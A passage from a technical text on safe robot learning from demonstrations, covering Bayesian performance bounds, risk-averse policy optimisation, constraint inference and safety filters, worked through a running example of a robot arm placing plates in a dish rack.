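For the plate, suppose the engineer knows the weights for placement (+10) and time (−0.5), but no recording contains a hard contact, so the demonstrations don't determine the contact weight. Say it is 0 with probability two fifths, and +2, +1 or −6 with probability one fifth each.

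| Contact weight | Return of gentle motion | Return of fast motion |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 6 | 12 |
| +1 | 6 | 10 |
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| −6 | 6 | −4 |
| Mean | 6 | 6.8 |
| Worst fifth | 6 | −4 |

A robot that maximises the mean return will choose the fast motion and bang the plate. The 90 per cent lower bound is −4 for the fast motion and 6 for the gentle one, so a robot that maximises the bound will correctly choose the gentle motion. Under the true weight of −3, the fast motion has a return of 2, which is above its bound and well below its mean.

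The result depends heavily on δ. At 80 per cent confidence, the fast motion's bound jumps to 8, because four of the five entries give it at least that much, and the wrong motion again has the highest bound. The team should therefore choose δ before seeing the bounds, based on how much harm choosing the wrong motion could do.

### Removing the solver

Brown and Niekum (2017) developed an earlier version of this method in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put an upper bound on a policy's regret, which they call its loss, and corrected the bound for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the 95 per cent quantile of the loss would be the 950th smallest value, but their formula gives the 961st, which ensures with 95 per cent confidence that sampling error has not made the bound too low.

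They tested the method on 200 random 9 by 9 grid worlds with perfect demonstrations. The bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. The bound held in 98 per cent of cases. An older theoretical bound gave 142.59 and 47.53, although no loss in these grids can exceed 10. The test was somewhat favourable, because the program was given the right features and the true rewards came from the same distribution as its prior.

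In a driving simulator, a single demonstration of 100 steps was enough to rank three policies correctly. The bound on the loss was 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A cruder bound, based on the largest difference in feature counts, ranked the car-avoiding policy last because that policy, unlike the demonstrator, kept to the right-hand lane.

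Like other classical Bayesian IRL methods, this one has to find the best policy under every sampled reward, and it uses the result to compute both the likelihood and the loss. In the driving task, Brown and Niekum found these policies with Q-learning, which needs no dynamics model but requires training in a simulator.

Bayesian REX avoids the solver in both places because it learns from rankings and bounds the return instead of the loss, so its bound doesn't show whether a much better policy exists. In the plate example, the gentle motion has a bound of 6, but it would still score 6 points less than the fast one if contacts were worth +2.

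### Policies that do nothing

Brown and colleagues tested the bounds on four Atari policies saved at successive stages of training on the true score. They also tested a no-op policy, which never presses a button. In Beam Rider, this policy survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps.

| Beam Rider policy | Mean return over sampled rewards | 95% lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
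| A (least trained) | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 |
| D (most trained) | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| No-op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

The no-op policy ranks first by the mean and last by the bound. Per step, its mean is about 0.001 and its bound about −0.016, so the value of an idle step varies only slightly across the sampled rewards. Over 100,000 steps, those small differences add up to a very large one. The bound therefore depends on the length of a run as well as on what the policy does.

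These returns are in the units of the rescaled weights, not game points, so a bound of 31.5 means little without another policy to compare it with. A team building a robot would need a familiar policy of acceptable quality for this comparison.

The Breakout results were less clear. In this game, the no-op policy never releases the ball. The table also includes a policy that Brown and colleagues trained on the single most probable reward. They computed the bounds twice, first with the original 12 recordings and then with two more added.

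| Breakout policy | True score | Mean, before | Bound, before | Mean, after | Bound, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| No-op | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the change, the bounds made the no-op policy look safer than policy A (1.0 against 0.5), even though policy A breaks a few bricks. They also made the best policy by far look the riskiest, with a bound of −370.2. Brown and colleagues think this happened because the best original demonstration scored only 32 and none of the demonstrations reached the top layers of bricks, so the rankings could not rule out rewards that penalise hitting those layers.

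One of the two added recordings was a run of the high-scoring policy, which was ranked above all the others. The other was a run of the no-op policy, which was ranked below them. Both errors disappeared after the program repeated the inference. This is good evidence that people can correct an error they have noticed, but because the second test used the same two policies as the new rankings, it provides little evidence that the bound would catch a new error.

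The bound was further off in Seaquest, where it was 842.5 for the no-op policy and at most 25.4 for any genuine policy. Adding one ranked segment of the no-op policy lowered its bound to −578.2. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the bound ranked the no-op policy below the four checkpoints without extra rankings, bringing the total to three of the five games.

A Beam Rider comparison is more troubling for anyone who trains a policy on the learned reward and then checks it with the same posterior. Over 2,000 steps, a policy trained on a Bayesian REX reward had a bound of 38.1 and a true score of 649.4, while a policy trained on the true score had a bound of 19.5 and a true score of 2,135.2. Training on the learned reward had apparently produced behaviour that scores too high under nearly all the sampled rewards. A bound is more informative about a policy that wasn't trained on those rewards, and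 it can't replace the independent measures used in a re-optimisation test.

Simpler estimates of uncertainty also failed in some cases. In Beam Rider, an ensemble of five T-REX networks gave policy D a bound of −304.0, below policy A's −119.5. In Breakout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network gave the no-op policy a bound of 3,912.4 and policy D a bound of 28.5.

### Training a policy to be cautious

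A bound measures how badly a finished policy could do. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL), Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) use the same sampled rewards to choose the policy. BROIL does not maximise value at risk, partly because that problem is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) and partly because value at risk ignores how bad the worst cases are. For example, the fast plate motion has an 80 per cent bound of 8 whether the lowest possible contact weight is −6 or −600.

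BROIL uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst cases. For the fast motion, the average over the worst fifth is −4 with a weight of −6 and −1,192 with a weight of −600. The program then maximises

λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and a lower value means more caution. With the original weights, the fast motion scores 6.8λ − 4(1 − λ) and the gentle one scores 6, so the robot chooses the fast motion only if λ is above about 0.93.

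In one small grid, the demonstrator walked only on white cells, so the penalty for red cells was uncertain. BROIL drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior. The policy with the best mean return took a shortcut through the red cells. A policy that minimised the risk of doing worse than the demonstrator avoided them. A third policy, which maximised the CVaR of the return itself, still crossed one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the detour contains more of them. An engineer who wants the robot to avoid whatever the demonstrator avoided should therefore measure risk relative to the demonstrator.

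BROIL finds the policy by linear programming, which requires known transition probabilities and a finite list of states. Javed, Brown and colleagues removed both requirements with PG-BROIL, described in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021). In each round, the program runs the current policy, scores every run under every sampled reward, and finds the rewards under which the policy does worst. It then gives those rewards extra weight in the next policy update. If the robot currently makes the fast plate motion, λ is 0.5 and the tail is the worst fifth, the sampled reward with a contact weight of −6 gets 60 per cent of the weight in the update and the other four get 10 per cent each. The same runs are used for all the sampled rewards, so each update needs no more runs than ordinary training.

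One of their tests resembles the case of the glass on the counter. A simulated two-joint arm had to reach a target, and the posterior came from five comparisons between recordings that never entered a certain region of the table. The sampled weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1. During training and testing, the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The results table gives averages over 200-step episodes.

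| Method | Steps in the uncertain region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Policy trained on the single best-fitting reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Policy trained on the mean reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Both the best-fitting reward and the mean reward happened to give the unknown region a positive weight, so policies trained on them often entered it. PG-BROIL mostly stayed out of it and spent at least as long at the target as they did. The results varied a lot between episodes, and each method had only three training runs, but the difference in the first column is large.

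In a second task, a simulated robot collected rubbish after learning from three comparisons. PG-BROIL picked up 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 1.6 for a policy trained on the mean reward. Javed and colleagues reported the result for the best λ they tried, but an engineer who didn't know the true reward could not identify that λ. Extreme caution can also make training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy trained with the most cautious setting, λ = 0, had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2.

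Brown, Niekum and Petrik state that BROIL does not guarantee safety. It makes a policy robust to disagreement among the sampled rewards, but it does not correct an error they all share.

### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

A robot can also use a bound to decide whether to ask for more demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) calls a set of demonstrations sufficient if, with probability at least α, the policy's regret is no more than a threshold ε. Raw regret depends on the scale of the reward, so the paper divides it by the difference between the best policy's return and a random policy's. A value of 0 then means the policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random.

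If contacts are worth +2, the gentle plate motion returns 6, the best motion returns 12 and a motion chosen at random averages 4.33, so the gentle motion's normalised regret is (12 − 6)/(12 − 4.33) = 0.78. Under the other four contact weights, its regret is 0.63, 0.40, 0.40 and 0. The 90 per cent upper bound is 0.78, which is too high for most purposes.

Now a person ranks the gentle motion above the fast one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the contact weight is −6 rises from 20 to 79 per cent, and the bound falls to 0.40. A second, independent comparison with the same result raises that probability to 97 per cent and lowers the bound to 0. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot would stop asking after two comparisons.

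Trinh and colleagues also offer a second criterion, which requires the policy to beat a given baseline by a chosen percentage. This suits a team that already has a safe but slow policy. Trinh and colleagues first checked their bounds in 5 by 5 grid worlds with four features. The bounds were high after one or two demonstrations and close to zero after five or six, and they were correct in almost every grid.

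They then compared the stopping rule with two simpler ones in grid, driving, moon-landing and lava-avoidance tasks. One stops when several demonstrations in a row leave the policy unchanged. The other holds out some demonstrations and stops when the policy predicts their actions. Either could stop too soon in the plate task, because ten more gentle recordings would leave the policy unchanged and match its predictions but contain no evidence about hard contacts. Trinh and colleagues report that robots using their rule reached the performance that user-study participants asked for, without needing too many demonstrations, and that robots needed fewer if they could choose the starting states. However, the rule relies on classical Bayesian IRL, so it needs a solver.

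### Testing a robot that already has a reward

Sometimes a team knows what it wants a robot to do but has to check one that someone else trained. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this check to a driving test that uses the same small set of questions for any robot. The paper calls a policy ε-aligned if, from every state, its return under the team's reward function is within ε of the best possible. A good test keeps the chance of passing a misaligned robot and the chance of failing an aligned one below chosen limits.

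A short test can provably establish exact alignment if the robot chooses optimally under its own reward and that reward is a weighted sum of features the tester also uses. The tester can ask for the weights, for rewards or values in particular states, or for preferences between trajectories. For the three plate motions, the tester only needs to ask whether the robot's reward is strictly higher for the gentle motion than for the fast one, and whether it is strictly higher for the gentle motion than for idling. Any robot that answers yes to both and chooses optimally under its reward will make the gentle motion.

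The word "strictly" matters because a reward of zero everywhere is as consistent with banging the plate as with making the gentle motion, so a robot with that reward must fail the test. The number of questions also depends on what the robot can do. If it can give up after one second, the test needs a third question.

If the tester can only watch the robot's actions, exact verification is impossible in general. Brown, Schneider and colleagues therefore compared approximate tests in grid worlds, and tested preference questions in a simulated driving task where neither the tester's reward nor the robot's could be written down. They also proved that observing a policy in two specially built environments can be enough to verify alignment across infinitely many others. This result is of limited use for learned robot policies, which are rarely optimal under any reward the tester could specify.

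### What the guarantee assumes

A 95 per cent bound covers 95 per cent of the posterior, which measures belief. The policy will actually meet the bound 95 per cent of the time only if the assumptions behind the posterior are right. Brown and colleagues list three such assumptions for Bayesian REX: good features, accurate preferences and a sampler that has explored the posterior properly.

The true reward must be expressible in the chosen features. If the plate features omit hard contacts, the fast motion's return is 8 under every sampled reward. Its bound is then also 8, with no apparent uncertainty, although its true return is 2. More samples or a smaller δ would not help. Detecting a missing relevant feature was one of the problems Brown and colleagues left for future work.

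An incorrect ranking can be just as harmful if the program treats it as too reliable. Suppose someone watching a video without force readings prefers the fast plate motion. With the usual β = 1, this single comparison cuts the probability of the −6 weight from 20 per cent to about 0.001 per cent and raises the fast motion's 90 per cent bound from −4 to 8. With β = 0.1, that probability falls only to 10.3 per cent and the bound stays at −4. Brown and Niekum found the same effect when demonstrators in their grid worlds acted at random a fifth of the time. Bounds calculated for nearly perfect demonstrations often understated the loss, whereas those calculated for demonstrations with more mistakes were usually correct but looser. If the team is unsure how reliable its raters are, it should compute the bound for several values of β and use the lowest bound.

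The sampler can fail without the bound showing it. In the Atari experiments, it took 200,000 steps from one random starting point, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth after that, leaving 9,750 samples. If the chain never reaches the region around a contact weight of −6, the fast motion again looks safe. A simple check is to start several chains from different weights and compare their bounds. Neighbouring samples in a chain also resemble each other, so the correction for sample size, which treats them as independent, is too small.

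The experiments described here used games, grid worlds and simulated robots, and most gave the program hand-chosen features. In principle, an engineer could freeze a large progress reward model and sample only the weights of its last layer, as Bayesian REX does with its smaller network. But such a model may have no feature for contact force, and then the bound would not account for hard contacts at all. For large models, ensembles are easier to build, but their members can make the same mistakes, as they did in Bakshi and Bose's drawer task.

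The bound also describes a policy's average return, not its worst run. If a policy smashes the plate once in every 100 attempts on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 runs will include no smashed plate, and the measured feature counts will then miss this failure. Measuring them on a real arm also means running the policy 100 times before anyone has shown that it is safe.

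## Adding safety limits that do not depend on the reward

Under a reward function, a large enough gain can make up for any harm. With the original plate weights, the gentle motion scores 6 and the fast one 2. If someone in a hurry raises the penalty per second from 0.5 to 2, the gentle motion scores −6 and the fast one −4. The robot then bangs the plate, although nobody decided that plates matter less. A *constraint* instead removes motions from consideration. With a ban on hard contacts, the robot makes the gentle motion however large the time penalty is.

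A ban suits harms that no gain should offset, such as pressing on a person's hand, provided the robot can always avoid them. If a bent wire makes every placement a hard contact, a robot banned from hard contacts has to leave the plate on the counter. A penalty is usually better for small knocks, because it lets the robot accept one when the alternative is worse. A third option is a budget that limits the average, such as at most 0.5 hard contacts per plate. A task with a reward and one or more budgets is called a *constrained Markov decision process*.

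### Inferring a ban when the reward is known

Constraints can be as hard to write down as rewards, so researchers have also tried to infer them from demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the engineer supplies a reward and a dynamics model. Its algorithm looks for bans that explain why the demonstrator passed up behaviour with a higher return. It uses the maximum entropy model, in which a ban removes trajectories from Z, which makes the remaining ones more probable. In each round, the algorithm adds the ban that makes the demonstrations most probable.

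Suppose the engineer knows the weights for placing the plate and for time, and every recording shows the gentle motion. Without a penalty for contacts, the gentle motion scores 6, the fast one 8 and idling −5, so the model gives the gentle motion a probability of 0.12. Banning hard contacts excludes the fast motion and raises that probability to more than 0.9999, while banning idling barely changes it. The algorithm therefore bans hard contacts. A single recording of the fast motion would rule out this ban, because the recording would have probability zero under it.

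The conclusion depends on knowing the reward. If the demonstrator likes slow motions, so that each second adds 0.5 to the reward, the gentle motion has a probability of 0.88 even without a ban, and the same recordings are only weak evidence that a ban exists. Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people navigating around an obstacle.

In 2021, Malik and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks and continuous states, calling it *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. Their method learns a cost function by maximum entropy IRL, but its inner loop solves a constrained reinforcement learning problem. It learns by acting in the environment, so it doesn't need a dynamics model, but it still requires a known task reward.

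### Whether a separate constraint adds anything

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that the constrained inner loop is unnecessary. Programs often solve a constrained problem by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the robot exceeds the cost limit and lowering it otherwise. But when the program is also learning the cost, it can learn λ times the cost as a single penalty. The paper proves that this is equivalent to the constrained problem if multiplying any allowed cost function by a positive number gives another allowed one. The problem then becomes ordinary IRL with a known task reward and an unknown penalty.

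They report that this simpler method matched or outperformed earlier ones on a set of simulated control tasks. One practical change keeps the learned cost mostly positive, so that it can only discourage behaviour, and pushes it towards zero wherever the demonstrator went. The result suggests that a well-learned penalty can replace a constraint in the task where the robot learned it. The method starts from the true task reward, so the result doesn't show that a single reward learned from scratch could also replace a constraint.

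The equivalence is less useful when a budget has to carry over to another task. Suppose the demonstrators are allowed an average of 0.5 hard contacts per plate and otherwise care only about placement and speed. Their best policy uses the fast motion for one plate in four and the gentle motion for the rest. A penalty can explain this mixture only if both motions score the same, which requires a penalty of 1 per contact. Both then score 6, so always using the fast motion is also optimal under the learned reward, even though it makes two hard contacts per plate and the limit is 0.5. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some constrained tasks, every reward that IRL could return has an optimal policy that is unsafe.

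Suppose a second group of demonstrators has the same budget but loses 2 points per second. The penalty that explains their behaviour is 4 per contact, so no single penalty fits both groups. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the task rewards are known. A total ban avoids the problem, because any large enough penalty enforces it in both tasks. But demonstrations give only a lower limit on that penalty, as with the detour around the glass, so a penalty learned in a relaxed kitchen may be too small in a busy one.

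### Certifying mixtures of safe demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues developed a method called CoCoRL that infers constraints without knowing the demonstrators' rewards or the dynamics. It assumes that every demonstrator stayed within the same budgets, and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features. A demonstrator's expected cost is then w · f, where f is the list of average feature counts and w the unknown weights. If two demonstrators with counts f₁ and f₂ both stayed within a budget b, then for any share λ between 0 and 1,

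w · [λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂] = λ(w · f₁) + (1 − λ)(w · f₂) ≤ b.

Any policy whose feature counts are a weighted average of safe ones is therefore safe too, whatever w and b are.

The counts for the plate can be written as (contacts, seconds). If one demonstrator averages (0, 8) and another (1, 6), CoCoRL certifies any policy that averages (0.5, 7), the point halfway between them. It doesn't certify the fast motion, (2, 4), which lies on the same line but beyond (1, 6). The true limit might be one contact per plate, which both demonstrators stay within and the fast motion exceeds.

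With more demonstrators, the certified set is the convex hull of their counts, which contains every point that can be reached by averaging them. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is safe to assume, because for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and budgets fits all the demonstrations and makes that policy unsafe. The method is therefore very cautious. It would not certify a motion with no contacts that takes seven seconds, because it does not assume that fewer contacts are safer. An engineer who knows that no budget requires more contacts or more time could add every point that has no more contacts and takes no more time than a certified one.

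Like a lower performance bound, the guarantee covers averages, not single runs. A robot that makes the gentle motion in three-quarters of its runs and the fast motion in the rest also averages (0.5, 7), so CoCoRL certifies it even though it bangs one plate in four. If no run may have more than one contact, the engineer has to add "this run had more than one contact" as a feature. Assuming the second demonstrator made exactly one contact in each run, both demonstrators score 0 on that feature, while the robot averages 0.25 and so falls outside the hull.

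Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in a driving simulator, at a four-way intersection. The features included speed, heading and position, and whether the car crashed, left the road or broke the speed limit. The demonstrations were synthetic, with different rewards but the same constraints. Every policy that the program found inside the certified set was safe in the tests, and with about 200 demonstrations the policies also earned high returns. When the program found no policy inside the set, the car stood still before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward.

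Maximum entropy IRL was often unsafe in the same tests, although it received the demonstrators' true rewards. Its policies usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and failed to keep safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when a penalty learned from left and right turns was applied to driving straight on. Lindner and colleagues think the penalty was no longer the right size, as in the plate example with two costs per second.

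CoCoRL's constraints also held when the other drivers changed from very defensive to very aggressive. The reason is in the proof, which uses only feature counts and budgets. If those mean the same thing in the new setting, a policy whose counts lie inside the hull is safe there, whatever the dynamics. But someone has to measure the policy's counts in that setting, and the hull may not contain a useful policy.

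### When a learned constraint depends on the robot

Other methods learn which states are forbidden, and those constraints are harder to transfer. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sets of states. The *failure set* contains the states in which failure has happened, such as a car touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube* also contains every state from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car one metre from the tree at high speed. The failure set depends on where the tree is, while the tube also depends on the car's brakes and steering.

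A competent driver avoids both the failure set and the tube, because entering the tube leads to the failure set. The best policies are therefore the same whether the driver is told to avoid the failure set or the tube, so we cannot tell from safe demonstrations which instruction the driver was following.

Qadri and colleagues prove that a common form of constraint learning recovers the tube. The method trains a policy to maximise reward plus entropy with no constraint, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the demonstrator visits. Because of the entropy term, the unconstrained policy sometimes enters states from which it cannot recover. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator maximises the same sum and so visits every state except these at least occasionally. The states that only the unconstrained policy visits are therefore exactly the tube, and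 the ideal classifier gives them infinite cost. Demonstrations recorded from a person also miss many safe states, so in practice the learned region may be larger than the tube or have a different shape.

Suppose an arm carrying a plate moves at 1 metre per second towards a glass and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) = 10 cm to stop, so at this speed the tube begins 10 cm from the glass. With a heavy pan, the arm can brake at only 2 metres per second squared and needs 25 cm. A constraint learned with the plate would treat 15 cm as safe, but with the pan a collision is already unavoidable at that distance. A constraint learned with the pan would be safe for the plate but needlessly cautious.

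Shaped rewards cause a similar problem when the robot changes. An engineer who plans to change the arm, the gripper or the load should define the failure itself, such as contact with the glass, and recompute the tube for each new case. Recomputing it requires a dynamics model, and the alternative is to record new demonstrations with the new arm or load.

The tube is useful if the robot stays the same. A limit that covers only the failure set acts too late, because no command can help once the arm touches the glass.

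### Limits while the robot is still learning

An inferred constraint doesn't prevent damage while the robot is still learning to satisfy it. In the driving simulator, CoCoRL's policy search relied heavily on random exploration to find its first policy inside the certified set. In Finn and colleagues' dish task, the plate cracked during training. A robot that practises under a partly learned reward therefore needs safety limits that apply from its first movement.

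The simplest safety limits restrict where the arm may go and how hard it may push. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents run robot training on eight two-armed stations without supervision. Before training starts, the agents build the safety limits with human feedback, and training cannot change them. If a robot leaves its permitted range of positions and movements, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot resets the scene. The rewards in this system are programs written by the agents, not inferred by IRL, but the limits would work with either.

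The gripper also closes with limited torque instead of moving to a fixed width, so a bad contact makes it stall rather than break something. Xiao and colleagues consider this essential because nobody is there to intervene. But the arm's other joints follow position commands, so the gripper's limit may not cap how hard the arm presses a plate against the rack. For the dish task, an engineer should limit the torque in those joints as well.

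If the learned reward is mostly negative, ending an attempt at a limit could give the robot a reason to violate that limit, because ending the attempt stops the negative rewards, as with the emergency stop described earlier. ENPIRE's robots gain nothing by failing early because their success reward is 0 or 1. The engineer should track the number of limit violations during training. A rising count would be a reason to change how the program values the end of an episode.

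### Filtering the policy's actions

A *safety filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would lead to danger. Many filters use a *control barrier function* h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It isn't enough to require that h stay positive after the next action, because a fast arm could pass that check until it was too late to stop. The usual condition also limits how quickly h may fall:

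[h(next state) − h(current state)]/Δt + α(h(current state)) ≥ 0,

where Δt is the length of a time step and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose h is the distance from a person's hand beyond a chosen minimum, the time step is 0.1 seconds and α(h) = 2h. At 20 cm, the arm may come at most 4 cm closer in the next step. At 5 cm, it may come only 1 cm closer, so it has to slow down as it approaches. If the arm can't brake that quickly, h has to take its speed into account too, because otherwise the arm may reach a state in which no action passes.

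Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, learn h from people. In their method, SECURE, a person demonstrates the task and also shows states that are nearly dangerous, for example by moving an arm close to a stationary robot. A network learns to give the safe states positive values and the nearly dangerous ones negative values. SECURE then filters the actions of a policy trained with AIRL:

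1. Sample a batch of actions from the policy.
2. Predict the next state for each action and keep the actions that meet the condition.
3. If too few pass, sample more widely, especially along the directions that seem unsafe, and check again.
4. Average the actions that passed, which usually keeps the robot moving towards its goal.
5. Carry out the average if it also passes, or otherwise the nearest action that does.

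The table compares SECURE with AIRL alone in a simulated driving task with 16 other cars, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a top-heavy block, and a real-world task in which a robot arm cuts food beside a person.

| Task | Success, AIRL | Success, SECURE | Dangerous cases, AIRL | Dangerous cases, SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among cars | 46.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
| Pushing a block | 52.9% | 96.6% | 31.3% | 0% |
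| Cutting food (ten runs) | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The filter clearly prevented many accidents, and in the block task it also improved success, since a toppled block can't reach its goal upright. Part of the improvement may come from the nearly dangerous states, which AIRL never received. The cutting result is uncertain because there were so few runs. The 12.5 per cent rise in success reported in the paper's abstract is one more successful run out of ten. With no accidents in ten runs, the true accident rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

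The learned h also classified 4.1 per cent of the unsafe states as safe when Yang and colleagues compared it with a known formula in a simple navigation task. They describe SECURE's protection as empirical, not absolute. They also report strong results with up to half of the safety labels flipped. If half the labels are flipped at random, they contain no information about safety, so that result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

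AIRL needs no dynamics model, but SECURE needs one to predict the next state for each action. Stronger guarantees depend more heavily on the model. Wan and colleagues explain that a barrier function can guarantee safety for every trajectory the modelled dynamics allow, but that a neural network approximating this function must be checked separately before the same guarantee applies.

Other filters compute which states the robot could reach. Wan and colleagues describe a simulated experiment by Thumm and Althoff in which a robot arm learned a task beside a person. The filter allowed an action only if the arm could still stop before the person could come within its range. The arm also learned a better policy, because collisions no longer ended its practice early. Most of these filters need a dynamics model, but the survey describes one method, BRSL, that computes the reachable states directly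 from data.

DriveIRL (2022), a planner that drove a car in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, applies a simple safety filter before its learned reward. It generates many possible trajectories, removes those that fail the filter, and scores the rest with a reward function learned from human driving by maximum entropy IRL. Because the filter runs first, the planner cannot choose a trajectory that fails it, however highly the reward would score that trajectory. The learned reward still decides among the trajectories that pass, so the filter doesn't correct a preference for rude or uncomfortable driving.

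### Human takeover

A person can also watch the robot and take over the controls. In HIL-SERL, a system surveyed by Wan and colleagues, an operator corrects a real robot during reinforcement learning, and the program adds the corrections to its training data. Within a few hours, the robots succeeded almost every time on precise manipulation tasks. Another system, ThriftyDAgger, reduces the need for constant attention by alerting the operator when a state is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure.

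Operator takeover works best for mistakes that develop slowly. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre in the half second an operator takes to react, so a person can't prevent most hard contacts. If the team saves the states just before each takeover, it can use them as the nearly dangerous states that SECURE needs instead of staging them.

### Which protections need a dynamics model

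| Protection | What it relies on | Dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Torque limits | Motor torque | Not needed |
| Position limits | Joint positions and a margin for stopping | Not needed if someone measures the stopping distance |
| Human takeover | The operator's attention and reaction time | Not needed |
| CoCoRL | Feature counts of safe demonstrations | Not needed, but finding a policy takes trial runs or a simulator |
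| Scobee and Sastry's inferred bans | The task's reward | Needed |
| SECURE | Safe and nearly dangerous states | Needed to predict one step ahead |
| Checks of reachable states | Positions of people and obstacles | Usually needed |

A filter's model can be much simpler than a model of the whole task. To keep a knife away from a person's arm, Yang and colleagues assumed a model of the robot's forward kinematics, which gives the position of each part of the robot from its joint angles. A filter that prevented hard contacts by predicting them would also need to model how a plate slides against a wire rack, so a torque limit is the better first protection for the dish rack.
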